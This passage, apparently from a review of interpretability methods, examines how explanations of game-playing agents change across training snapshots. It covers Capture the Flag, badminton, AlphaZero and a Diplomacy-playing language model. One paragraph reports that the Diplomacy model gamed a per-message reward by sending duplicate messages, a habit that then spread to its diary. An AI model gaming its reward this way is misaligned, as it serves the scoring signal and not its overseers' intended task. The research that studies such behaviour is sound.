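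Researchers should therefore compare snapshots along a lineage, the chain of parameter copies and updates from which a snapshot descends. Each snapshot has only one parent, but a lineage can branch when several agents copy the same one, or end when its last member copies another agent. An explanation can hold in one branch and fail in another, and a lineage that has ended has no later snapshots to test it on. To reconstruct lineages, researchers need a log of every copy, with its time, donor, recipient and new settings. They also need this log for ROA-Star's exploitative exploiters, which start from the main agent's parameters.

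Members of the final population also tend to share a single ancestor. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their 2017 runs, one with agents playing Atari games and one with networks that generate images. In both, every final member descended from the same initial member, though several large branches had survived for a long time. The number of initial members with descendants in the population cannot rise, because each copy has just one donor.

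Lineages in a population would merge even if performance were pure luck. In a population of 30, the bottom six agents might copy random members of the top six in each round. If the ranking is random every time, two agents have about a 2% chance of having the same parent in any one round, and about an even chance of sharing an ancestor within 35 rounds. Lasting differences in skill should make lineages merge faster.

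If all 30 agents in such a population scout early, they may have inherited the habit from one ancestor instead of learning it independently. Scouting may even have spread only because that ancestor was good at something else. The evidence that scouting is useful would be stronger if the habit had appeared separately in several branches, or in a second run with new random parameters.

A final agent's family tree leaves out some of what a functional explanation needs. The agent's ancestors may have trained against opponents whose own lineages later ended. Those opponents passed on no parameters to the final agent, but they helped determine what its ancestors learnt. Researchers who save only the winning lineage lose the evidence about these opponents.

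### Thirty agents playing Capture the Flag

DeepMind applied PBT to Quake III Arena, a competitive first-person video game. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues published the results in *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019). Their earlier version, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), describes the method and analysis in detail.

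In Capture the Flag, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their base. The agents played five-minute, two-on-two games on maps that changed from game to game, and they saw the same kind of screen image as a human player. Each of the 30 agents in the population trained for about 450,000 games.

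For each training game, the system drew one agent at random and then three others, favouring those of similar skill. It then split the four into teams at random. If *q* is the estimated probability that the first agent beats a candidate, the candidate's weight in the draw is proportional to

exp(−18 × (*q* − 0.5)²)

If the first agent would beat a candidate 75% of the time, that candidate is about a third as likely to be drawn as an evenly matched one. At 90%, it is about an eighteenth as likely. The same draw supplied teammates and opponents, so a functional explanation has to cover both. All four players came from the current population. Unlike AlphaStar's league, this system did not use frozen snapshots as training opponents, so the agents did not have to keep practising against old strategies.

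The system periodically estimated how often two copies of one agent would beat two copies of another. If the stronger agent's estimated win rate was high enough, probably at least 70%, the weaker agent copied its parameters, settings and rewards, then waited at least 1,000 games before its next change. The threshold is uncertain because the wording in the 2018 version, read literally, would have an agent copy any rival that it expected to beat less than 70% of the time, including some weaker ones.

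These estimates came from Elo ratings, which are unreliable in a game with strategy cycles. Suppose a population in the invented game plays Rush 10% of the time, Expand 10% and Defend 80%. Rush wins 29% of its games and Expand wins 55%. Elo ratings fitted to those results predict that Expand would beat Rush about 75% of the time, so a rusher would copy an expander, even though rushers beat expanders in 80% of games. A copy is therefore evidence that the donor had better results against the population, but not that it had an advantage over the agent that copied it. It is unknown whether anything like this happened in Capture the Flag.

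### Rewards that evolve with the policies

Agents that received a reward only for winning learnt nothing, because the result of a five-minute game is weak evidence of which of thousands of actions helped. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent a table of 13 internal rewards, one for each type of event, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the other team score. The rewards' initial sizes were random. Reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to earn more internal reward, while population-based training favoured agents whose rewards led them to win.

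After a copy, each inherited value had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. If these changes were independent, about half of all copies left all 13 rewards unchanged. Rewards therefore changed much more slowly than policies. Doubling a reward within a single lineage would take about four upward changes, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. A population's average reward could shift faster if agents copied a rival that had started with different values.

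Early in training, the agent received a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting opponents capture a flag both doubled.

A functional explanation has to include these values. In the invented game, with the same population of 80% defenders, Expand is the best response if only winning counts. But an agent might earn 1 point for a win and 0.3 points for attacking early, whatever the result. Rush then earns 0.29 + 0.3 = 0.59 points on average, Expand 0.55 and Defend 0.52, so reinforcement learning will push the agent towards Rush, the plan that wins least often. The agent rushes because its current reward table gives points for early attacks, not because its opponents expand or because rushing wins. It will probably keep rushing until PBT replaces the table.

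Home-base defence in Capture the Flag is a real example of this problem. The behaviour became more common towards the end of training, which Jaderberg and colleagues note is consistent with the larger penalty for opponents' captures. But better attackers could also have made defence more valuable, and could explain why the larger penalty helped agents win. A researcher could separate the two effects by training two copies of one snapshot further against the same late population, one with the old penalty and one with the new. If defence increased only under the new penalty, the change in reward would have to be part of the explanation.

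A comparison of differently trained agents gives some evidence that the evolved rewards changed what the agents learnt. The researchers tested them in a version of the game without opponents, where two copies of an agent only had to find and carry flags. None of the agents in the table had trained on this version.

| Training | Rewards | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Quake's standard points | 9 |
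| PBT | Quake's standard points | 14 |
| PBT | Evolved | 23 |
| PBT, with a network that works at two speeds | Evolved | 37 |

The increase from 14 to 23 came with a change in the rewards. The test had no opponents, so differences in how the agents fought can't explain the increase. But the rewards also changed how the rest of the population played, so the agents with evolved rewards had learnt alongside different teammates and opponents. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of an agent's own rewards.

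### What the networks came to represent

Jaderberg and colleagues tested which facts about the game could be read from an agent's internal state. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had the flag, and asked each about five moments from the recent past to the near future, which gave 200 features. For each feature, they trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on 4.5 million game situations. They repeated the test at several points in training and also probed an untrained network.

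Each probe's score measures how well it ranked situations where the answer was yes above those where it was no. Guessing scores 50%. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91% on the fully trained agent and 70% on an agent trained by self-play.

Facts about the agent's own base became readable first, followed by facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Facts about tagging and the teammate's situation came later. An explanation of the network's internals from early in training would therefore soon have been incomplete, though an early claim that the network represents the agent's own base could have stayed true throughout.

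The researchers also looked for single neurons that each tracked one fact. They recorded 100 games against Bot 3, a scripted opponent of medium strength, and for each fact found the neuron whose activity best indicated whether it was true. A neuron counted as selective if its activity gave the right answer more than 97% of the time. The full agent had four such neurons and the self-play agent had two. One of the four was active when the agent's teammate was holding the flag.

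After 45,000 games, the network already represented whether its teammate had the flag, but the representation was spread over many neurons. A single neuron selective for this appeared at around 200,000 games. The claim that the network represents the teammate's flag status would therefore hold at both points, but the claim that this neuron represents it would hold only at the later one. Choosing the broader wording in advance makes an explanation more likely to hold in later snapshots, but less useful to someone who wants to know where to intervene.

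The 97% mark is easier to reach for rare events. If the teammate held the flag in only 2% of the recorded moments, a rule that always answered no would be right 98% of the time and pass. Also, without an intervention on the neuron, the result does not show that the policy uses the fact.

### Behaviours that came and went

The researchers wanted to describe behaviour without choosing the categories by hand, so they cut games into two-second pieces and recorded 56 facts about each moment, such as which room the agent was in and who was visible. A neural network compressed each piece into a short list of numbers, and a clustering method sorted the pieces into 32 groups. Many groups matched tactics people would recognise.

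Early in training, agents began waiting in the opponents' base for the opponents' flag to reappear. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. "It follows its teammate" would have explained the behaviour of a mid-training snapshot well, but not that of the later, stronger agents. Similarity to human play also peaked before training ended. According to a chart in *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's account of the project (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), the agent's mix of behaviours was closest to that of human players at 200,000 games, of the stages tested, shortly after its rating had passed that of strong human players.

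On that account, following declined because agents learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. The behaviour counts alone cannot confirm this functional explanation. A change in the test opponents cannot explain the decline, because the researchers recorded 1,000 games for each agent against the same scripted Bot 3. But the teammate did change, because each agent played alongside a copy of itself. A late agent may have followed less because its late teammate gave it less reason to. Pairing late snapshots with mid-training teammates would help distinguish a change in the agent's own policy from a change in the situations its partner creates.

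The findings also differ in how much of the population they cover:

| Finding | Evidence | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and training settings over time | Games and records from the run | Population of 30 |
| Who copied whom | Family tree of the run | Population of 30 |
| Readable game facts | Probes at several points in training | "The agent" |
| Selective neurons | 100 games against Bot 3 | One agent at a time |
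| Frequency of behaviours | 1,000 games against Bot 3 | One agent at a time, paired with its copy |

The 2018 analysis refers to "the FTW agent" (short for "For The Win") without giving its place in the population or its lineage, which leaves some doubt about the neuron result. If the network at 45,000 games was an ancestor of the one at 200,000, training concentrated a spread-out representation in one neuron. If it belonged to another lineage, the two networks might have represented the fact differently, as separately trained networks can. Shared ancestry among the agents makes the finding more likely to apply to many of the 30, but the researchers would have to repeat the test on several of them to find out.

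### Does a larger population make explanations more general?

The Capture the Flag agents still had habits that opponents could learn to exploit. Two professional game testers played a fixed pair of agents on one complicated map. After six hours they could win consistently by charting the routes the agents preferred and coordinating to avoid them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games. The testers had explained the behaviour of one pair of snapshots well enough to beat them, but the explanation didn't carry over to new maps.

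Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested whether training against more opponents makes a policy harder to exploit. They trained one agent, the protagonist, against *n* opponents that differed only in their random initial parameters. Despite the title, their method has no copying step, so it is not PBT in the sense used here. The protagonist and each opponent trained for the same number of steps, so the whole run took *n* + 1 times as many steps as the protagonist's training alone. Czempin and Gleave then froze the protagonist and trained new attackers against it.

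In a zero-sum version of Laser Tag, protagonists trained for 25 million steps. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform a protagonist trained by self-play. That number generally rose with population size, though the results were noisy. With 80 opponents, attackers needed almost twice as many steps as against self-play, but training the protagonist had taken about 80 times as much computation. Attackers that kept training eventually beat these protagonists too. Against the self-play agents, attackers' average results got worse after about 20 million steps, which suggests that their training was less stable. How the protagonists rank therefore depends partly on when the attack stops.

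The results were different in the second game, Simple Push, where one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other has to work it out, partly by watching. Training the uninformed player against two opponents made it significantly harder to exploit, but using 4, 8 or 16 brought no clear further gain. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation.

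These results concern how easily an attacker can exploit a policy, and they don't show whether explanations of a policy trained against many opponents are less specific to any one of them. A network can become harder to exploit by learning a single style of play that works against every opponent, or by learning to recognise each kind of opponent and storing a separate reply. In the second case, a researcher would need many opponent-specific explanations instead of one general one. Czempin and Gleave conjecture that a single style may be easier to learn when the opponents are diverse enough, but they measured attackers' training time and returns, which don't distinguish the two cases. The Capture the Flag analysis doesn't distinguish them either, since it did not compare explanations across populations of different sizes.

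A direct way to test the explanation "it rushes because most opponents expand" is to remove opponents and check whether Rush is still the best response. Suppose a snapshot in the invented game trained against one rusher, seven expanders and two defenders, a mixture against which Rush wins 65%. If any single opponent is removed, Rush is still the best response, with a win rate between 63% and 70%. If all seven expanders are removed, Rush wins only 30%, while Defend wins 60%. The explanation therefore depends entirely on the expanders as a group, not on any single opponent. Confirming what the agent would have learnt without the removed opponents still requires retraining it without them.

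Copying makes this kind of dependence more likely. If the seven expanders descend from one recent ancestor, they may share the same weaknesses and give the snapshot little more variety than a single opponent would. They could also disappear together if they all copied a new agent that did better. Jaderberg and colleagues list difficulty keeping a population diverse as a limitation of their method. A population of 30 may therefore contain far fewer than 30 distinct opponents. Researchers can check this by comparing what the agents do and how recently their lineages split.

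## How can one tell what changed between two snapshots?

Training records usually show each snapshot playing opponents from the same point in training. If a late snapshot behaves differently from an early one in those records, its policy may have changed, its opponents may be creating different situations, or both. A researcher who saved the opponents along with the agent can separate these possibilities by running new games that pair snapshots with opponents they didn't face during training.

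### Old and new policies against old and new opponents

Suppose an agent in a strategy game builds early defences in 20% of its games at the time of an old snapshot and in 70% at the time of a new one. The researcher freezes both policies and both opponent mixtures, then plays each policy against each mixture. The table gives invented figures for how often the agent defends early.

| | Old opponents | New opponents |
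|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 20% | 35% |
| New policy | 50% | 70% |

The training records contain only the 20% and the 70%. The researcher can use the other two figures to split the 50-point rise. Switching only the policy adds 30 points, and switching only the opponents adds 15. If these effects added up, the new policy would defend early in 65% of its games against the new opponents. It does so in 70%. The remaining 5 points are an interaction, because the new policy reacts more strongly than the old one to the change in opponents.

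This split starts from the old snapshot. If we work backwards from the new one instead, the policy accounts for 35 points and the opponents for 20. These add up to 55 because each figure now includes the interaction. Both calculations are correct, so anyone who reports the policy's share has to say which opponents the figure refers to.

The number of games matters too. With 1,000 games per combination, the standard error is about 2 points for the policy's share and about 3 points for the interaction. The policy has clearly changed, but the interaction could be due to chance.

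The researcher also has to keep each opponent mixture fixed. PFSP chooses opponents based on the agent's win rates, so running it separately for each policy would give the two policies different opponents within the same column. Reusing the opponent shares recorded during training is safer.

Even the 30 points don't establish that the agent now decides differently when it sees the same thing. Suppose the old opponents prepare an early attack in 20% of games and the new ones in 60%. The old policy defends in 50% of games with an attack coming and in 12.5% of the rest, while the new policy defends in 90% and 40%. These rates reproduce all four figures in the table, and in this case the policy's response to an attack has changed.

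But the table would look the same if both policies defended exactly when a scout saw an enemy army, and the new policy just scouted more. The old policy's scouts would see an army in 20% of games against the old opponents and 35% against the new ones, and the new policy's scouts would see one in 50% and 70%. A fixed-state probe can distinguish better scouting from a changed rule for defending by giving both snapshots the same sighting of an army and comparing how often they defend.

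### Playing against ancestors

Researchers who evolved controllers for simulated robots faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In competitive co-evolution, two populations, such as pursuers and evaders, each evolve to beat the other. Both may get much better while the pursuers still catch the evaders half the time. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. One therefore can't tell from a flat win rate whether either population has changed.

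Cliff and Miller (1995), in *Tracking the Red Queen*, proposed testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of earlier generations. They called the resulting chart "Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponents". The test extends the crossed comparison to the whole history of a run, and usually measures win rates instead of a particular behaviour.

The next table applies the test to the latest snapshot in three imaginary runs. In the improving run, each generation gains 100 Elo points. In the cycling run, the agent and its opponent move together through the invented game's three plans, from Rush to Defend to Expand and back to Rush, and the latest snapshot plays Rush.

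| Opponent | Nothing changes | Steady improvement | Strategy cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One generation older | 50% | 64% | 80% |
| Two generations older | 50% | 76% | 20% |
| Three generations older | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| Four generations older | 50% | 91% | 80% |

Results against current opponents are identical in all three runs. Someone who tested only against opponents from one generation back would think the cycling run was improving fastest, so the test needs opponents from several generations.

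In Simione and Nolfi (2019), strategies make local progress when they become more effective against current competitors, historical progress when they become more effective against earlier ones, and global progress when that improvement extends to new ones. Beating earlier competitors is evidence only of historical progress. Testing for global progress requires opponents from outside the run, such as agents someone else trained.

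According to Simione and Nolfi, competitive co-evolution experiments up to 2019 had shown no long-term global progress. Populations usually kept abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies. AlphaStar's main agents did better that year, consistently beating their older versions. But they had also trained against those versions, so this ancestral test partly repeated their training. Their results against held-out strategies gave more independent evidence.

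### Probing a badminton player

Win rates against ancestors can show that something changed without showing what the agent now does differently. *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) combined these win rates with fixed-state probes of agents that learnt badminton in a simulator. After hitting the shuttle, an agent also chooses its recovery, which is one of 25 places on the court to move to while the opponent replies. The agent's only reward comes from the result of the rally.

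The agents trained for 6 million steps, mostly against their own snapshots. For the first 3 million steps, the training system strongly favoured the newest snapshots. It then switched to a mixture of 70% older snapshots, 20% recent ones and 10% scripted players.

For one training run, Ding played frozen snapshots against 30 opponents saved at intervals of 200,000 steps, with 200 rallies per pairing. Later snapshots usually beat earlier ones, but some patches of the win-rate matrix did not follow this order. A snapshot could be strong against recent opponents and still vulnerable to an older style. A single cell is weak evidence of such a vulnerability, because an even result over 200 rallies has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. In a row of 30 pairings, luck alone would put one or two outside that margin. A block of neighbouring cells that all deviate in the same direction is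 stronger evidence.

The matrix also has a boundary near 3 million steps, when the opponent mixture changed. Snapshots from after the change won most of their rallies against many of the earlier ones. A comparison over five random seeds suggests that the opponents mattered. Agents that kept facing mainly the newest snapshots stopped improving at around 3 million steps, while those with the broader mixture improved until 5 or 6 million.

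To find out what the agents had learnt, Ding fixed the positions of the shuttle and both players, then sampled the shots that each snapshot would play. The recovery probes also fixed the shot and one simulated reply from the opponent. Every snapshot received the same input, so any difference beyond sampling noise came from the policy.

Movement and shot choice both changed during training. The later policies did not always return to the centre of the court. After a short shot, for example, they might follow the shuttle towards the net to cover a reply there. Their shots also depended on the opponent's position. They became likely to play fast, deep shots when the opponent was out of place, and softer, shorter ones when the opponent was already waiting at the back.

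Ding summarised the probes with two measures. The effective number of choices is 2 if a policy's choices are as varied as an even split between two options. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares a snapshot's probabilities with those of the untrained policy. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and about 0.69 if they don't overlap.

| | Shots | Recovery positions |
|---|---|---|
| Situations probed | 27 | 81 |
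| Effective number of choices, late in training | about 1.3 | about 2.15 |
| Divergence from the untrained policy, late in training | about 0.17 | about 0.48 |

The effective number of recovery positions rose from 1.69 to 2.15, so training made recovery somewhat more varied. The divergence figures show that the policies had moved away from their starting point, but not whether they were still changing late in training. Two late snapshots that each have a divergence of 0.48 from the untrained policy could be identical, or they could have moved away from it in different directions. Studying a particular update requires measuring the divergence between the snapshots before and after it.

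The averages also give every probed situation the same weight, however often it occurs in real rallies. A large change in a rare situation could raise the average while hardly affecting play. A researcher can also report an average weighted by how often each situation occurs, as long as both snapshots use the same weights. Otherwise a change in opponents would change the weights and affect the comparison again.

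### Overriding what the agent learnt

After the probes showed that recovery had changed, Ding tested whether the change affected results. In each test, the policy chose its shots as usual, but the simulator sent the player to the available position nearest the centre of the court. Ding ran this test on every snapshot from five training runs.

After 6 million steps, agents with learned recovery averaged about 1683 Elo, compared with about 1429 for the same agents with centred recovery. At that difference in rating, learned recovery should win about 81% of rallies against centred recovery. It won 79.4% of a separate set of 1,000 rallies.

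The two versions use the same network and would choose the same shots in the same situation, so the gap must start with the recovery override. This is good evidence that the learned positions matter to the policy that learnt them.

The override does not isolate the value of a single recovery decision, because a player sent to the centre meets the next shuttle from a different place, plays a different shot, and gets a different reply. Ding therefore describes the gap as the "total competitive consequence" of the override. Part of the gap may arise because the shot policy learnt alongside the learned recovery and now has to play from unfamiliar positions. An agent that had always returned to the centre during training might have learnt shots that suit this habit and lost much less by playing from there. The gap also does not show which opponents made the learned positions advantageous.

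A researcher could adapt the test to compare two snapshots by letting the new network choose the shots and the old network choose the recoveries, then swapping their roles. This would show how much the change in recovery contributed, whereas Ding's override compares learned recovery with a rule that the agent may never have followed.

The simulator's physics also affected the results. The snapshot from 6 million steps won 86.5% of rallies against the one from 3 million under normal conditions, but only 54% when Ding reduced the drag on the shuttle by 20%. Any claim about how much better one snapshot is than another has to include the test conditions.

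### Mapping where a decision stays the same

A probe tests one situation, so it can miss changes in how a policy acts in similar situations. Suppose an old snapshot defends when it sees at least five enemy soldiers, and a new one when it sees at least three. Both defend in a probe with eight soldiers, but only the new one defends in a probe with four.

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) systematically searches the states around a given state. It first changes one feature by one step, for example by moving the agent one square. If the policy still chooses the same action, the search continues outwards from the new state. The robustness region is the connected set of states in which the policy chooses that same action. The method also finds the smallest change that alters the action.

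When the number of soldiers in view can range from 0 to 10, the region around eight soldiers covers six states for the old snapshot and eight for the new one. Starting from eight, the old snapshot changes its decision when there are four fewer soldiers, and the new one when there are six fewer. The comparison therefore detects the new snapshot's lower threshold, even though both snapshots defend at eight soldiers.

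Elashkin and Grumberg tried the method at different points in training on a small game in which a taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination on a grid. The table gives the policy's action in two situations and the size of the robustness region around each.

| Situation | Untrained | Halfway through training | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi is with the passenger | Drive north, 9 states | Pick up, 3 states | Pick up, 3 states |
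| Taxi has to reach the passenger | – | Drive north, 1 state | Drive south, 125 states |

A larger region is not always better. Picking up is correct only when the taxi and passenger are in the same place, and the three states in that region differ only in the destination. Driving south is correct in many more states, so a large region there suggests that the policy has learnt something general. The 1-state region halfway through training belonged to a wrong decision that almost any change would have reversed.

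Comparing region sizes can be misleading when the action also changes. The 9 states are the region for driving north and the 3 states are the region for picking up, so the smaller number doesn't mean that an existing tendency to pick up became narrower. Even when the action and the size both stay the same, the researcher should check that the regions contain the same states.

Neither of the games that Elashkin and Grumberg tested had opponents. In a competitive game, the opponent's position and units would be further features to vary. The region would then include situations that the agent has never practised because current opponents don't create them. Including these could be useful, since later opponents might create them. The method also assumes that the policy always chooses the same action in the same state. For a policy that chooses its actions randomly, the researcher would need another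 criterion for the region, such as a probability of defending above 80%.

### Comparing snapshots as sets of rules

Rules that people can read can also approximate a policy. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) recorded what agents did and described each situation with a fixed list of facts, such as the direction and distance of another agent. A program then looked for the shortest set of rules that fitted the agents' choices. One rule it found was to move left when the target was no more than 15 units to the west.

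Two sets of rules can be compared by their syntactic distance and their semantic distance. Syntactic distance measures how different the written rules are. For each action, it is the fraction of all distinct conditions in the two sets that appear in only one set. Semantic distance measures how different the recommended actions are. For each situation, it takes the fraction of all recommended actions that only one set recommends, then averages this over many situations. Both distances range from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

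Suppose one rule is to move down when the adversary is at most 10 units to the south, and another is the same except that the limit is 15. Their syntactic distance is 1 because the written conditions are not identical. If the adversary is equally often 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 units to the south, and we count situations where neither rule applies as agreement, the rules disagree only at 15. Their semantic distance is then 0.2.

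The competitive test used a game called Simple Adversary, which has two landmarks, one of which is the goal. Two "good" agents know which landmark is the goal, and they get more reward when one of them is close to it and the adversary is far from it. The adversary gets more reward for being close to the goal but doesn't know which landmark it is. All three agents trained together, and the researchers averaged their measurements over five runs.

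The semantic distance between the adversary and the good agents was very high, as expected given their opposing aims. More surprisingly, the distance between the two good agents was nearly as high. Veronese and colleagues think the good agents probably developed complementary strategies, such as each covering a different landmark. If so, an explanation of one good agent would not apply to the other, even though they had the same task and trained in the same games. The distances kept changing after the average reward levelled off.

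The researchers also calculated an activation rate for each action, which is how often the rules recommended that action when an agent took it. For the good agents, the rates for all four directions rose together. The adversary's rate was much higher for moving right than for moving left early on, but the two were similar by the end. Its rates for moving up and down fell to zero.

Veronese and colleagues attribute this fall to the adversary rarely moving vertically. They say the landmarks were often almost level with each other and the good agents quickly learnt to cover both, so the adversary went back and forth between them without success. This is a functional explanation that involves the opponents, but the measurements don't test it. The game placed the landmarks at random in a square, so they should be one above the other as often as side by side. A rate of zero could also mean that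 the adversary still moved vertically but the rules no longer fitted. Counting its vertical moves would show whether it did, and playing the late adversary against early good agents would show whether its behaviour depended on the later agents' better defence.

The researchers judged each fact's importance by how often it appeared in the rules. The position of an opposing agent mattered most, and the other facts were about equally important. Scrambling the values of any one fact reduced the overall activation rate only slightly. The rules also fitted games with the landmarks closer together or further apart almost as well as the original game. These results suggest that the rules did not depend heavily on one fact or one layout. However, a high activation rate alone does not prove that an explanation is good, because rules that recommended every action in every situation would score 100%.

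In Simple Adversary, the distances compare different agents at the same stage of training. To follow one agent over time, Veronese and colleagues took a car crossing a road junction and measured how far its rules at each stage were from its final rules. Both distances fell slowly, semantic distance more steadily. Small differences in wording persisted after the recommended actions had largely settled.

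The choice of measure also mattered in a warehouse game with two cooperating robots. The semantic distance between the robots fell for every action except turning right, while the syntactic distance barely fell at all. Even at the end of training, the extracted rules matched only about 30% of the robots' choices. When rules miss most of a policy's choices, a change in distance may come from the rules and not the policy. A researcher can check this by extracting rules twice from different games played by the same snapshot. The distance to another snapshot's rules is evidence of different behavior only if it is clearly larger than the distance between those two sets.

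### What changed in a Diplomacy player?

The relevant facts are harder to list in advance for an agent that negotiates in ordinary language. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model as it learns Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. The researchers had 6,400 transcripts from two training runs of 25 updates each. Only one run improved, and the main analysis used 900 of its transcripts.

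The researchers ran the transcripts through a different language model, Gemma, and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to break Gemma's activity into many separate features that tend to respond to particular kinds of text. They looked for features that became more or less active in the player's own words as training went on. A language model then grouped similar features into hypotheses, for example that the player increasingly adopted an imperial persona. Because the features came from Gemma and not from the network that was learning to play, these hypotheses explain the player's behaviour rather than its internal workings.

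Three other language models judged the hypotheses. Each saw one short passage from early in training and one from late, and had to say which was which, both with and without the hypothesis. Of the 29 grouped hypotheses, 26 (90%) significantly improved the judges' accuracy. So did 9 of 20 individual features and 3 of 14 hypotheses that a language model had drawn from summaries of the games.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence of change during training than it seems. For a hypothesis about a growing behaviour, the researchers took the late passage from text where the relevant features were active and chose the early one at random. A judge who had read that imperial language increases could pick the passage with more of it. The test therefore mainly shows that the judges could recognise the behaviour from its description. The evidence that the behaviour became more common is the correlation between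 the features and the training step. In a smaller check with both passages chosen at random, feature-based hypotheses still improved accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 8 in the original set-up.

People found the hypotheses less useful than the judges did. Three experts who had helped build the training environment rated 85% of the grouped hypotheses as helpful on average. But when 32 volunteers used the hypotheses to tell early passages from late ones, only 8 of the 18 tested improved their accuracy, and the other 10 reduced it. Seven of the 12 feature-based hypotheses helped, but only one of the six drawn from summaries did. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three hypotheses that both groups tested.

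| The player increasingly... | Language-model judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| divides the map into "yours" and "mine" | +42 | +52 |
| adopts an imperial persona | +47 | +35 |
| switches to foreign languages | +34 | −28 |

The study collected only 277 answers from volunteers, or about 15 per hypothesis, so these figures are rough. Several of the passage pairs for the foreign-language hypothesis contained no foreign text, which may explain why it did so badly. A correct description of a rare change may be of little use to someone who sees only a short passage.

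The features also showed a difference between the successful and unsuccessful runs before the rewards did. The two runs earned similar rewards until the ninth update, but from the sixth they differed in a feature linked to using the right command to end a phase of the game.

Some changes had more to do with the rewards than with diplomacy. The player earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during movement phases, and it began sending duplicates. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Yan and colleagues suggest that the rewarded habit of repeating messages had spread to the diary. Someone who looked only at how the other players reacted to repeated messages would have missed the reward.

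The researchers also tested whether the behaviours they had found improved play. They added descriptions of ten of them to an untrained model's instructions and compared its scores with and without the descriptions, in ten games each. The average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. Yan and colleagues report this as statistically significant, but their test statistic of 2.91 corresponds to 20 games per group. With ten, the same averages and spreads give about 2.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The researchers also tested all ten behaviours together, so the result can't show which of them helped.

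The other six players were probably not learning. GoodStartLabs' *Diplomacy RL*, the description published with a trained Diplomacy player, reports that the player always played France against six frozen copies of the language model Grok 4 Fast. That player very likely came from the successful run, since the main training settings match and two of Yan's co-authors work at Good Start Labs.

The study is therefore evidence about how one policy changed against opponents with fixed policies. Even frozen opponents reply differently when they receive different messages, so the transcripts still combine changes in the player's policy with changes in the situations it faced. The researchers have results only for the old-opponent column of the crossed comparison. To fill in the other column, they would have to train the other six players too, or replace them, then play both an early and a late snapshot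 against the new group.

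## Which explanations have survived further training, and which have not?

The tests described so far can show whether an explanation still holds after more training, but few researchers have applied them to a league. The best evidence comes from studies that repeated a measurement on snapshots of an agent trained against itself, or that attacked a program again after its developers had tried to repair it.

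### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learnt chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) looked for human chess concepts, such as material and king safety, in snapshots of its network from many points in training. The researchers took a fixed set of positions from human games and calculated the value of each concept in every position. They fed the positions to each snapshot, recorded the activity in each layer, and trained a separate linear probe for every combination of concept, layer and snapshot.

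As in a fixed-state probe, every snapshot received the same positions. Many concepts became easier to read from about 32,000 training steps onwards.

The researchers also tracked AlphaZero's opening preferences, meaning the probabilities that the network gave to different early moves. These changed during training and differed between four runs of the same algorithm that started from different random seeds. After the first moves of the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, some runs came to favour a pawn move as Black's reply, while others favoured a knight move known as the Berlin Defence. The claim "AlphaZero prefers the Berlin Defence" is therefore true of only some fully trained networks.

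AlphaZero used self-play without a league, so each run produced its own opponents. We therefore can't tell whether the runs diverged because of their initial parameters or because of the games that followed.

*Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023) later used the program's training history to search for chess concepts that human experts might not know. The researchers tested whether an earlier snapshot could learn a candidate concept from example positions. This test shows whether knowledge can pass from a later network to an earlier one, but not whether a network keeps what it has learnt when training continues.

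### Refitted and unchanged probes

The AlphaZero researchers refitted their probes for each snapshot. A researcher can test a stronger claim by training a probe on the old snapshot and applying it unchanged to the new one.

Suppose two units matter in a network that plays a strategy game. In the old snapshot, unit A is 1 if the opponent has expanded and 0 if not, and unit B is 1 if the agent's own army is large and 0 if not. Each fact is true in half of the test situations, independently of the other. The researcher's probe outputs "expanded" whenever unit A is above 0.5. The table shows how often the probe is right after two different updates.

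| | Old snapshot | New snapshot, units A and B have swapped roles | New snapshot, unit A's values have risen by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged probe | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Refitted probe | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The refitted probe shows that a simple calculation can still extract the information from the network, but it would give the same result if training had moved the information to different units. The unchanged probe tests whether the new snapshot encodes the information in the same way, and its result in the second column correctly indicates that the encoding has changed.

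The third column shows how an unchanged probe can mislead. Unit A still tracks expansion perfectly, but its values are now 2 and 3, so the probe always outputs "expanded". The researcher can catch this by checking whether the unit is more active when the opponent has expanded than when it hasn't. The unit would pass this check in the third column and fail it in the second.

Reusing a probe unchanged makes sense only within a lineage. Neither a reused probe nor a refitted one shows that the policy uses the information; showing that requires an intervention. A refitted probe can score well because the fact is easy to work out from the input. For example, AlphaZero's network receives the board, which determines whether a player is in check. A score that rises during training is therefore more informative than a high score at a single point.

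The AlphaZero results support the claim that later networks contain readable information about chess concepts, but they do not show that a concept stayed in the same place or affected move choice in the same way. A representation can change while a broad claim about it stays true, as happened with the representation of a teammate's flag in Capture the Flag.

### One set of features for several snapshots

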